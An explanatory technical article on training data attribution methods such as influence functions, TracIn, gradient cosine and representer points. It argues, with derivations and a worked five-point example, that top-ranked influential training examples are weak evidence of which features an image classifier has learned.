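# Using influential training examples to find out which features a classifier has learned

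## Classifiers, training examples and the idea of influence

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, which it learns to do from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training data attribution is the family of methods that trace one of the classifier's answers back to those examples. These methods score each example for its effect on the answer and rank the examples by score. Statisticians developed the first such measures in the 1970s and 1980s, largely to find unusual data points that distorted a regression line. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They and later researchers also used the rankings more ambitiously, to find out what a classifier has learned. A person looks at the highest-ranked examples, sees that they share a stripe pattern or a background,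 and concludes that the classifier uses that feature to tell the categories apart. This conclusion can be wrong for several reasons.

### Training a classifier

Suppose a classifier has to separate photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. It takes a photograph as a grid of pixel values and outputs two probabilities, one for "dog" and one for "fish". It computes them using a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, collectively written $\theta$. A neural network for images typically has millions of parameters. A training point is one photograph with its label. The test point is the photograph whose classification somebody wants to explain.

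Training requires a number for how wrong the classifier is on a given photograph, and this number is the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If a photograph of a fish gets a probability of 0.9 for "fish", the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training points as low as possible:

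$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th training point and $L(z_i,\theta)$ is its loss.

The search uses gradients. The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training software computes the gradient for a small batch of photographs, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Every training point therefore affects the classifier through its own gradient. A photograph that the classifier already gets right with high confidence has a gradient close to zero, so it barely changes the parameters.

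### Features and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that can change the prediction, such as fins, fur or blue water. If anglers' hands appear in many of the fish photographs and few of the dog photographs, parameters that respond to hands will lower the average loss, just as parameters that respond to fins do.

The hand would then be a shortcut (many papers write "spurious feature"), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The standard example, explained in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is a classifier that detects cows by detecting grass. This works for most photographs of cows, which show grass, but fails when the cow is on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a more exact definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training,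 the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but after deployment it no longer does.

A correlation in the training data becomes a shortcut only when the classifier learns to use it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) makes this distinction and gives an example in which photographs of a bird feeder with no bird in sight were classified as "hummingbird" with high confidence. Someone browsing the training photographs could have seen that feeders and hummingbirds go together, but not that the classifier had learned to use the feeder.

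Classifiers often learn shortcuts because of how the gradient changes during training. Once a shortcut fits most of the training points confidently, their loss flattens out and leaves little gradient to move the parameters towards the real features, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025). The classifier then overfits to the minority of examples where the shortcut fails.

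One documented case involves the tench, a freshwater fish with its own class in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. A large fraction of the tench training photographs show anglers holding up their catch. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes a method that alters a photograph to push a classifier towards a chosen class. When the chosen class was tench, human fingers and even faces appeared in some of the altered pictures.

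### Influence, and what it costs to measure

The plainest way to find out what a training point did is to train again without it. Write $\hat\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters that result when training leaves out $z_i$. The influence of $z_i$ on the test point is the change in the test point's loss:

$$I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-i}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

Suppose the loss on the test fish is 0.20, and rises to 0.26 after leave-one-out retraining without a certain photograph of a goldfish. The photograph has an influence of +0.06. It is a helpful training point because its presence lowers the loss. A harmful point has a negative score. For example, a goldfish mislabelled "dog" would probably raise the loss on the test fish. This sign convention follows *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). Koh and Liang's raw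 score has the opposite sign, so it has to be multiplied by −1 to match.

Scoring every training point like this takes $n+1$ trainings, one on the full data and one for each omission. This is practical for a small model. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* does it for a classifier that predicts the sex of 222 penguins from body measurements, and finds that removing the most influential penguin shifts the predicted probabilities by 1.2 percentage points on average. But with 1,000 training points and one day per training, the process would take almost three years, according to the same chapter.

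Retraining a classifier once for each training example is slow even on fast hardware. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) cut the time to train a small image classifier to 17 seconds on one processor, using half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. At that speed, 50,000 retrainings would take nearly ten days. One retraining per image is also not enough, because the starting parameters and the order of the images are random, so two trainings on identical data give somewhat different classifiers. That variation easily hides the effect of one image among thousands. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that halving the error in the estimate of a single point's influence takes about four times as many trainings. A hundred retrainings per image would take more than two and a half years.

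In practice, people estimate the effect of removing a training point. An influence function estimates it from gradients and the curvature of the loss, without retraining. A gradient cosine uses only the angle between the loss gradients of the training point and the test point. A datamodel is a linear model that predicts the classifier's output on one test point, given which training points were included. Ilyas and colleagues fitted theirs using hundreds of thousands of classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the data.

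Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) acknowledge in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that in deep networks these estimates can differ from the results of retraining. The definition of influence also matters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared different definitions on a logistic regression trained on pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for accurate calculation. One definition measured the change in test loss after a single small gradient step on a training point. Another measured the effect that influence functions describe, in which the point is given slightly more weight and the parameters settle at their new optimum. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Two methods can therefore disagree about which photographs mattered without either being wrong, because they define influence differently.

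### Three things that "similar" can mean

A training photograph can be related to a given photograph of a fish in three ways. A person may think the two look alike. The network may have similar internal representations of them, which are the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to its answers. Or the training photograph may be influential, which means that it changed the network's prediction for the fish. The three sets of photographs overlap a good deal, so they are easy to confuse.

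People and neural networks judge similarity differently. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) compared people's choices of the odd one out in sets of three images with choices derived from the representations of standard vision models. For images from broadly different categories, the models matched the majority human choice between 36% and 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 62% for agreement among people. One of the paper's examples of a relation that networks capture poorly is dogs and fish, which are both animals but look nothing alike. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background. When the task was to spot the image from a different category, agreement was 82% to 94% for classifiers and for models trained on images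 with captions. The mismatch therefore lies mostly in coarse and fine similarity relations, and less in telling categories apart.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for the properties behind such choices, using 4.7 million human judgments and 20 million simulated ones from an image classifier. Human choices depended mostly on meaning, such as whether something is related to food. The classifier's choices depended more on visual properties like roundness or greenness, or on mixtures of meaning and visual properties. Someone looking through top-ranked photographs will tend to notice what they depict, though the classifier may have responded to a visual property such as greenness.

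Closeness in the representation also differs from influence because, as Li and colleagues point out, it ignores the training label and the classifier's current error on the training point. Two near-identical photographs of a carp, one labelled "fish" and the other mislabelled "dog", have nearly the same representation but push the prediction in opposite directions. Koh and Liang give a real example from a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, where a correctly labelled training image of a 7 made the model less likely to classify a test image of a 7 correctly. Ilyas and colleagues compared ways of choosing which CIFAR-10 training images to remove in order to flip a prediction. Using datamodels, they estimated that removing 40 images would be enough for a fifth of test images. The best of the other methods, which included choosing by closeness in the representation, gave an estimate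 above 600.

The gradient cosine falls between these two ideas. It goes back to a notion of similarity that *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes as similarity "as perceived by the neural network", which is based on how well the network can tell two inputs apart. The ranking score compares loss gradients, so it also depends on the label. But a cosine ignores the length of the gradients, so a photograph that hardly moved the parameters can score as high as one that moved them a lot.

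The most direct comparison of visual similarity and influence comes from image generators, not classifiers. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) retrained generators on sets of 384 small images, blanking out one image each time. For 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images nearest in pixel values and the eight whose removal changed the picture most. The two lists shared at least one image for 283 of the pictures, compared with about 159 expected by chance. In further experiments, which switched off parts of a model instead of retraining it, the link between similarity and influence weakened as the training set grew. With 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a near-duplicate of the generated digit could leave no visible change, presumably because many other digits had the same effect. Classifiers may behave differently, as Ilyas and colleagues found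 that the images with the largest datamodel weights consistently looked like the test image. A similar-looking training image is therefore only a reasonable first guess at an influential one.

### From a ranking to a feature

Training data attribution ranks training photographs by how much they mattered for a prediction, but even a better estimate of their influence would not show which part of each photograph mattered. Feature attribution, which scores the pixels or words of an input, shows which part of the test photograph mattered but not where in the training data the classifier learned to respond to it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) illustrates both limits with a zebra. A heat map over the test photograph may highlight the stripes without showing whether the classifier learned stripes from zebras or from some unrelated pattern, and an influence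 score may single out one training photograph without showing which region of it mattered.

A human reader usually fills the gap, by an inference in three steps:

1. Rank the training points by their influence on a test point.
2. Look at the top of the ranking and notice what those points share.
3. Conclude that the classifier uses what they share.

Suppose the test point is a clownfish and the ten most helpful training photographs all show clownfish. They share orange and white stripes, and probably also sea anemones, blue water and a centred subject. The ranking does not show which of these features made the photographs helpful. A shared feature is also weak evidence if the other fish photographs have it too. *Influential Instances* calls a list of the top ten alone not very useful, largely for this reason, and instead fits a small decision tree to find what distinguishes influential penguins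 from the others, which turns out to be deep bills.

Readers may not notice that they are choosing which feature of a training example explains a prediction. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that predicts whether an animal eats meat, with a training photograph of a tiger as the explanation. A reader may assume that the classifier relied on the whiskers when it used something else, and will then wrongly predict its answers on other whiskered animals.

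The tench example shows how a true observation can lead to too broad a conclusion. An earlier visualisation method had suggested that a classifier detects tench by the hands holding them, which would make it worse at recognising tench without people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) tested this with new photographs from the web. The model recognised 40 out of 40 tench in people's hands and 39 out of 40 in a net. The drop in accuracy came from tench under water. The samples are small, and hands may still raise the score for "tench" when they are present, but the result shows that the classifier can recognise tench without them.

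Each kind of evidence about the inference bears on particular steps. Tests that compare estimated scores with actual retraining bear on the ranking. Studies of human readers bear on the noticing, as do methods that locate the influential region of a training photograph or compare many rankings by computer, because these methods do part of the noticing for the reader. Experiments with planted features bear on the conclusion. The experimenters add a feature such as a coloured square to some training photographs, so they know what the classifier has learned and can see whether the ranking leads a reader to it. Individual published cases involve all three steps, but usually have no known answer to check against. Theory bears on the ranking and the conclusion because it establishes what a high score measures, and therefore how much it could show about features even if every score were exact.

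## What the theory says a high rank means

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining without retraining the model. It uses calculus to find how the trained parameters respond to a tiny change in one training point's weight, then extrapolates to removing the point entirely, on the assumption that the response stays proportional to the change in weight. The derivation is an old one in statistics, and Koh and Liang set it out for classifiers.

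### From reweighting to a score

Write $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the $n$ training points and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give one training point $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$ and train again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Each point already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether.

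At a minimum the gradient is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lower the loss further. This has to hold for the new parameters too:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Let $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ be the change in the parameters. If $\Delta$ is small, the gradient of $R$ at the new parameters is roughly the old gradient plus $H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, which gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. The old gradient is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. Dropping terms that contain the product of $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$, which is tiny, leaves

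$$H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient measures the pull of $z$ on the parameters, and multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives how far they move. With a single parameter, a gradient of 0.3 moves it by $0.15\epsilon$ where the curvature is 2, but by $3\epsilon$ where the curvature is 0.1. Parameters move further in flat directions because the loss on the other training points hardly rises, so those points offer little of what Koh and Liang call "resistance".

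The last step is the chain rule. A small parameter change $\Delta$ changes the test loss by $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top\Delta$. Putting in $\epsilon = -1/n$ gives the estimated effect of removing $z$:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The factor $1/n$ is the same for every training point, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. The score is then the test gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. As before, helpful points have positive scores.

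Because $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$ does not depend on the training point $z$, Koh and Liang compute it once for each test point and take its dot product with the gradient of every training point. The ranking for one test photograph therefore orders the training photographs by how far their gradients extend along a single direction in parameter space. Two training photographs with quite different contents can receive the same score.

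The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets both conditions, but neural networks usually meet neither, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. Training normally stops before the loss reaches a minimum, at a point where it may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of $H$ to make it invertible. According to the same paper, damping moves the estimate away from the effect of leave-one-out retraining.

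In theory, stopping training early does limited damage to the ranking. Koh and Liang show that for a network near a minimum, the step that follows a reweighting splits into the movement that further training would have caused anyway and the movement that the influence function describes. The movement from further training is the same whichever training point gets the extra weight, so it shifts every predicted change in test loss by the same amount and does not affect the ranking.

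Training is partly random, so removing a training point changes the distribution of classifiers that training could produce. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines influence as this change. Experiments are needed to show how closely the estimates match retraining in real networks. The rest of the theory concerns what the score would mean if the match were perfect.

### The score as a product of four factors

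Logistic regression is the simplest classifier for which the score splits into readable parts. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a fish and $-1$ for a dog, and let $x$ be the list of numbers that describes a photograph. The model gives label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\theta^\top x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient is

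$$\nabla L(z,\theta) = -\,\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)\, y\, x$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Call it the error $e$. Substituting both gradients into the score gives Koh and Liang's formula, here with the sign turned:

$$\text{score} = (y_{\text{test}}\,y)\cdot e_{\text{test}}\cdot e\cdot \left(x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x\right)$$

The product $y_{\text{test}}\,y$ is $+1$ if the two labels agree and $-1$ if they differ. The next two factors are the model's errors on the test point and on the training point. The last factor compares the two inputs using the inverse Hessian, which gives some directions more weight than others. For a given test photograph, the test error $e_{\text{test}}$ is the same in every score, so it affects the size of the scores but not their order.

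**Badly fitted points rank high.** The training error $e$ multiplies all the other factors in a point's influence. Koh and Liang used a network whose last layer was in effect a logistic regression separating dogs from fish. One training image contained both animals, and the network gave its label a probability of 77%, against 90% for the next least certain image. The errors are 0.23 and 0.10, so with all else equal the ambiguous image would have more than twice the influence. A typical photograph classified with 99% confidence has an error of 0.01, while a mislabelled one can have an error near 1.

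The error term cannot be left out. When Koh and Liang dropped it from the formula for their model of handwritten 1s and 7s, many digits with almost no influence received high scores. But with the term included, a photograph can rank high because the model's error on it is still large, while hundreds of clear examples of the same feature rank lower. What the top-ranked photographs have in common may therefore be what makes them hard to classify. How much such outliers dominate real rankings depends on the score and the network.

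**Rare directions count more.** For logistic regression, the Hessian is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training points, with more weight on points the model is unsure about. A feature that varies a lot across the training photographs has high curvature, so it contributes less to $x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$. If two features vary independently, with weighted variances of 1 and 0.01, the same amount of agreement between the test and training photographs counts a hundred times as much on the second, rarer feature.

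If only three training photographs show a diver, those three largely determine the weight that the model gives to divers, but that weight may be close to zero. A high rank therefore shows which photographs the model learned from when it set that weight, and is poor evidence that divers affect how it classifies most photographs of fish.

**A training point of the opposite class can be helpful.** When the labels differ and the last factor is negative, the two minus signs cancel. A photograph of a dog can help the classifier recognise a fish by showing what fish don't look like. Koh and Liang found that the fifth most helpful training image for one photograph of a fish was a photograph of a dog.

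The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, matters here because raw pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two pictures is never negative either. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 in the digits example would count as helpful for a test 7 and every 1 as harmful, even though many of the 7s were actually harmful.

A small calculation shows how two inputs that look alike can get a negative last factor. Suppose that stripes and reefs usually occur together, and take the Hessian, with both features measured from their averages, to be

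$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The test fish is $(1, 0)$, with clear stripes and an average background. A training photograph is $(0.5, 1)$, with fainter stripes and a strong reef. Their plain dot product is $+0.5$, but $H^{-1}x$ is about $(-0.83, 1.67)$, which makes the last factor $-0.83$. The training photograph has stripes, but fewer than expected given its reef. If it shows a fish, it raises the weight on the reef and the weight on stripes falls to compensate, which makes the prediction for the test fish worse. If it shows a dog, both weights move the other way and the prediction improves, but not because of the photograph's visible stripes.

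The product form survives in deep networks, as Li and colleagues show. To a first approximation the score becomes

$$s_{\text{test}}^\top\,\left(J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1}J_{\text{train}}^\top\right)\,s_{\text{train}}$$

The vectors $s$ hold the derivative of each loss with respect to the network's outputs, so they serve the same role as the label and error. Each matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every output with respect to every parameter. The middle term therefore measures how much a parameter change that alters the output for one photograph also alters it for the other. It compares the photographs across millions of parameters instead of comparing two short lists of features.

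### Scores that leave something out

Inverting the Hessian of a large network is impractical, and several other scores avoid it. In their formulas, $g$ is the loss gradient of the training point and $g_{\text{test}}$ is that of the test point.

The gradient dot product replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix:

$$\text{dot} = g_{\text{test}}^\top g$$

The dot product of the training and test gradients is proportional to how much the test loss would fall after one small training step on $z$ alone. Like the full influence function, it scales with the model's errors on both $z$ and the test example, so badly fitted points still rank high. Because it omits the inverse Hessian, it doesn't adjust for rare directions or compensate for features that usually occur together.

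The gradient cosine also divides out the lengths of the gradients:

$$\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}^\top g}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g\|}$$

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, show what is left for a logistic regression with any number of classes. Let $r$ be the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is $r_c\,x$. Summed over the classes, the dot product of two gradients is $(r_{\text{test}}^\top r)(x_{\text{test}}^\top x)$, and dividing by the lengths gives

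$$\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g) = \cos(r_{\text{test}}, r)\,\cos(x_{\text{test}}, x)$$

The gradient cosine is therefore the error similarity times the input similarity. If the two photographs have the same label, the error similarity is never negative, because both lists of errors are negative for the true class and positive for all others. With more than two classes, the error similarity is also higher when the model makes the same kind of mistake on both photographs, for example when it partly mistakes two different carp for tench.

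With only two classes, $r$ is always a multiple of $(-1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. The error similarity is then exactly $+1$ or $-1$, so the gradient cosine reduces to label agreement times input similarity, regardless of the size of the errors. The photographs ranked highest by this score will look sensible because they share the test photograph's label and the model represents them similarly, even if they had little effect on the parameters. A related score, relative influence, multiplies each gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ before taking the cosine. This restores the curvature but still ignores the lengths of the vectors.

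TracIn looks at the whole course of training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version for training that uses one example at a time. Whenever training uses $z$, they record how much the test loss falls at that step, and then add up these falls. Summed over all training points, the scores equal the total fall in test loss from the start of training to the end. In practice nobody can record every step for every possible test point. Pruthi and colleagues instead use the parameters saved at $k$ checkpoints during training:

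$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)^\top\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage of training. TracIn is a sum of gradient dot products, so it ignores the Hessian and does not require training to have reached a minimum. It also counts what the network learned early on from a photograph whose gradient may be near zero by the end, a contribution that only the earlier checkpoints will show. Unrolled differentiation, a related method that takes more compute, follows the effect of a changed weight through every step of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that it too works for networks that have not converged.

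Representer points come from a different idea, a theorem that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove for networks with a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the last layer's weights $W$. Where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, the pull of the penalty on $W$ exactly balances the average pull of the training points. The last layer is then a weighted sum of the training points' representations, and so is every score that the network computes for a class before turning scores into probabilities:

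$$f(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,h_i^\top h_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial f(x_i)}$$

The vector $h_i$ is the representation of training point $i$ just before the last layer. Each term is that point's share of the class score, and the shares add up exactly to the score. The terms still include the training error, through $\alpha_i$, but they omit the curvature and any effect the training point had on the layers below. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that an influence function can instead account for the entire model.

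The formula also leaves out the test point's true label, because it uses the class score and not the loss. If the network calls a fish a dog, a training point that raised the "dog" score gets a positive value even though it is harmful. The choice between score and loss also affects the ranking. When Li and colleagues took one training step on each example, ranking the examples by the change in the test point's loss gave a markedly different order from ranking them by the change in its class score.

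Sui, Wu and Sanner, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, found a more serious limitation. In their experiments, representer points gave almost the same ranking for all test images that the network put in the same class. Four CIFAR-10 test images had the same top three training images, in the same order. The term for the training error outweighed the small differences between the test images. A person who noticed a shared feature in such a list would at best learn something about the class, and nothing specific to the test image. The lists also changed with the strength of the penalty.

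### A ranking that cannot tell stripes from a reef

The scores differ in many ways, but none contains a term for "stripes" or "reef". We can work out the consequences by hand with a made-up data set of five points. Each photograph is coded for two features, stripes and a reef background, with $+1$ if the feature is present and $-1$ if it is absent. The label is $+1$ for fish and $-1$ for dogs. Two training points are striped fish on a reef, $(1,1)$ labelled $+1$. The other two are dogs with neither feature, $(-1,-1)$ labelled $-1$.

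The model is ridge regression, which predicts $w^\top x$ and chooses $w$ to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \|w\|^2$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\left(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top + I\right)w = \sum_i y_ix_i$. All four points contribute the same amounts to both sums, because a dog's two minus signs cancel against its label:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}w = \begin{pmatrix}4\\ 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \left(\tfrac49, \tfrac49\right)$$

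The model relies equally on stripes and on the reef, as it must, since the two features always occur together. Now add a fifth training point, a striped fish without a reef, $(1,-1)$ labelled $+1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6 & 3\\ 3 & 6\end{pmatrix}w = \begin{pmatrix}5\\ 3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \left(\tfrac79, \tfrac19\right)$$

The weight on stripes is now seven times the weight on the reef, and the fifth point alone caused the difference. Someone who wants to know why this model relies more on stripes should find that point at the top of the ranking.

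The fifth point ranks last for an ordinary fish, $(1,1)$, because adding it doesn't change the prediction, which was $\tfrac49+\tfrac49 = \tfrac89$ before and is $\tfrac79+\tfrac19 = \tfrac89$ after. For a striped fish without a reef, $(1,-1)$, adding the fifth point raises the prediction from $\tfrac49-\tfrac49 = 0$ to $\tfrac79-\tfrac19 = \tfrac23$.

The representer formula gives every point's share. For this model, setting the gradient to zero also means that $w = \sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)\,x_i$, so each training point contributes its remaining error times its features. The four original points have errors of $\tfrac19$ in size, and each adds $\tfrac19(1,1)$ to the weights. The fifth has an error of $1-\tfrac23 = \tfrac13$ and adds $\tfrac13(1,-1)$. The total is $\left(\tfrac49+\tfrac13,\ \tfrac49-\tfrac13\right) = \left(\tfrac79,\tfrac19\right)$, as it should be. Taking the dot product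 of each contribution with a test point gives the shares of the prediction:

| Training point | Share for an ordinary fish (1, 1) | Share for a striped fish without a reef (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two fish on a reef | 2/9 | 0 |
| Each of the two dogs | 2/9 | 0 |
| The striped fish without a reef | 0 | 2/3 |
| Prediction | 8/9 | 2/3 |

Someone explaining the model's prediction for the ordinary fish would see four training points with equal scores, two with both stripes and a reef and two with neither. That list doesn't show that the model gives more weight to stripes. If the fifth training point had been a plain fish on a reef, $(-1,1)$ labelled $+1$, the weights would by symmetry have been $\left(\tfrac19,\tfrac79\right)$, with far more weight on the reef, and the scores for the ordinary fish would have been exactly the same. A model that gives more weight to stripes, one that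 gives more weight to the reef and one that weights them equally all produce the same list.

Using a different score does not help. The gradients of the ordinary fish and the fifth point are at right angles, so their dot product and cosine are zero, and the score is still zero with the inverse Hessian included. The zero is exact because the features take only the values $+1$ and $-1$ and the model has no constant term. With graded features, the fifth point might get a small score, but the list for an ordinary fish would still be mostly points in which stripes and reef go together.

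The influence function gets this zero right but is wrong for the other test point, the striped fish without a reef. It predicts that removing the fifth point would lower the output there by $\tfrac13\times\tfrac23 = \tfrac29$, but the true drop is $\tfrac23$. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that such shortfalls occur because removing a point also removes its share of the curvature, which the influence function treats as fixed. For linear and logistic regression, the paper corrects the estimate by dividing it by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, a measure of how much of the curvature in its own direction comes from that point. Here $h = \tfrac23$, and dividing $\tfrac29$ by $\tfrac13$ gives the true drop of $\tfrac23$. The correction matters most when a model has at least about as many parameters as training points. It becomes negligible when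 there are many training points per parameter, consistent with the classical result, cited in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026), that leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as the data grow.

Leave-one-out influence also understates the importance of features that appear in many examples. Removing one of the two fish on a reef lowers the prediction for the ordinary fish from $\tfrac89$ to $\tfrac67$, a drop of about 0.03, while removing all four original points lowers it to zero. If there were a hundred original points instead of four, removing one would lower the prediction by about 0.00005. Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection to leave-one-out influence in general, for training data that contain near copies. A feature that appears in half of the training set can therefore be essential to the classifier even if no single photograph that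 shows it has much influence.

### Test points where the features come apart

The five points suggest that a ranking can distinguish between two candidate features only on test examples that have one feature without the other. For stripes and reefs, that could be a photograph of a clownfish in a bare tank or of a plain fish on a reef. Such photographs may be scarce, often because the two features usually appear together, which is also what allowed the classifier to learn the shortcut.

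Sindlinger and colleagues deal with the same problem in language models by using pairs of sentences that differ only in the property being studied, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They rank each training sentence by the difference between its scores for the two sentences in a pair. For two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, the scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough to find the relevant training sentences.

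The same subtraction works on the five points. For two striped fish, one with a reef and one without, the model's outputs are $\tfrac89$ and $\tfrac23$, and the difference of $\tfrac29$ is the effect of the reef. Each original point contributes $+\tfrac29$ to that difference and the fifth contributes $-\tfrac23$, so the fifth did most to reduce the model's reliance on the reef. For two fish on a reef, one striped and one plain, the outputs are $\tfrac89$ and $-\tfrac23$. The fifth point ranks first, contributing $+\tfrac23$ to the difference, while each of the others contributes $+\tfrac29$. Comparing pairs shows what the ranking for an ordinary fish did not, but choosing the pairs requires suspecting beforehand that stripes and reefs matter.

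The example was also easier than a real network because its features were given. Each photograph was represented by two numbers, one of which stood for stripes. A deep network computes its own representation, and no theorem guarantees that any single number in it corresponds to stripes or to anything else a person would name.

The scores cannot name the features, because they depend on inner products of vectors, which stay the same when the axes rotate. The five points can also be described with the features "stripes plus reef" and "stripes minus reef", each divided by $\sqrt2$. The fish on a reef become $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and the striped fish without a reef becomes $(0, \sqrt2)$. In this description, the ordinary fish and its four influential points do share a single feature, that stripes and reef go together. Ridge regression gives the same predictions and scores with either description, so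 the scores give no reason to prefer one.

The training data can also be incomplete. In Koh and Liang's experiment with dogs and fish, the network had already learned its representation from other photographs, and only the last layer was trained on the dog and fish photographs. Ranking these photographs can show how that layer came to weight the existing features, but not where the features came from. Which features a deep network has, and which of them a group of influential photographs shares, depends on the network. Identifying them takes experiments that change the photographs or the training data.

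## Single cases in which a ranking seemed to reveal a feature

Much of the appeal of inferring features from a ranking comes from a handful of examples published between 2015 and 2023. In each, someone looked at a few top-ranked training points and described what they had in common. The best-known example compares two models that classify the same photograph of a fish.

### A clownfish in two models

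Koh and Liang trained two very different classifiers on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet. One was Inception v3, an image network already trained on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last, so training on these photographs could only change how the network weighted features it already had. It classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly.

The other classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which compares the pixels of a new photograph with those of the training photographs. The similarity of two photographs $x$ and $x'$ is

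$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|x-x'\|^2\right)$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is their distance in pixel values and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the similarity fades. If it is 0.37 at some distance, it is 0.018 at twice that distance and about 0.0001 at three times. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, in which fish count towards "fish" and dogs count against it. The loss of this model has a sharp corner, where the calculus behind influence functions breaks down, so Koh and Liang replaced it with a smooth approximation. On a similar model for handwritten digits, influences computed this way had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

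They then picked a test photograph of a clownfish that both models got right, and plotted the influence of every training photograph against its pixel distance from the clownfish. In the support vector machine, influence fell to almost nothing as distance increased. Nearby fish mostly helped the prediction, and nearby dogs mostly harmed it. In Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Both fish and dogs could help or harm the prediction, and one of the five most helpful photographs showed a dog.

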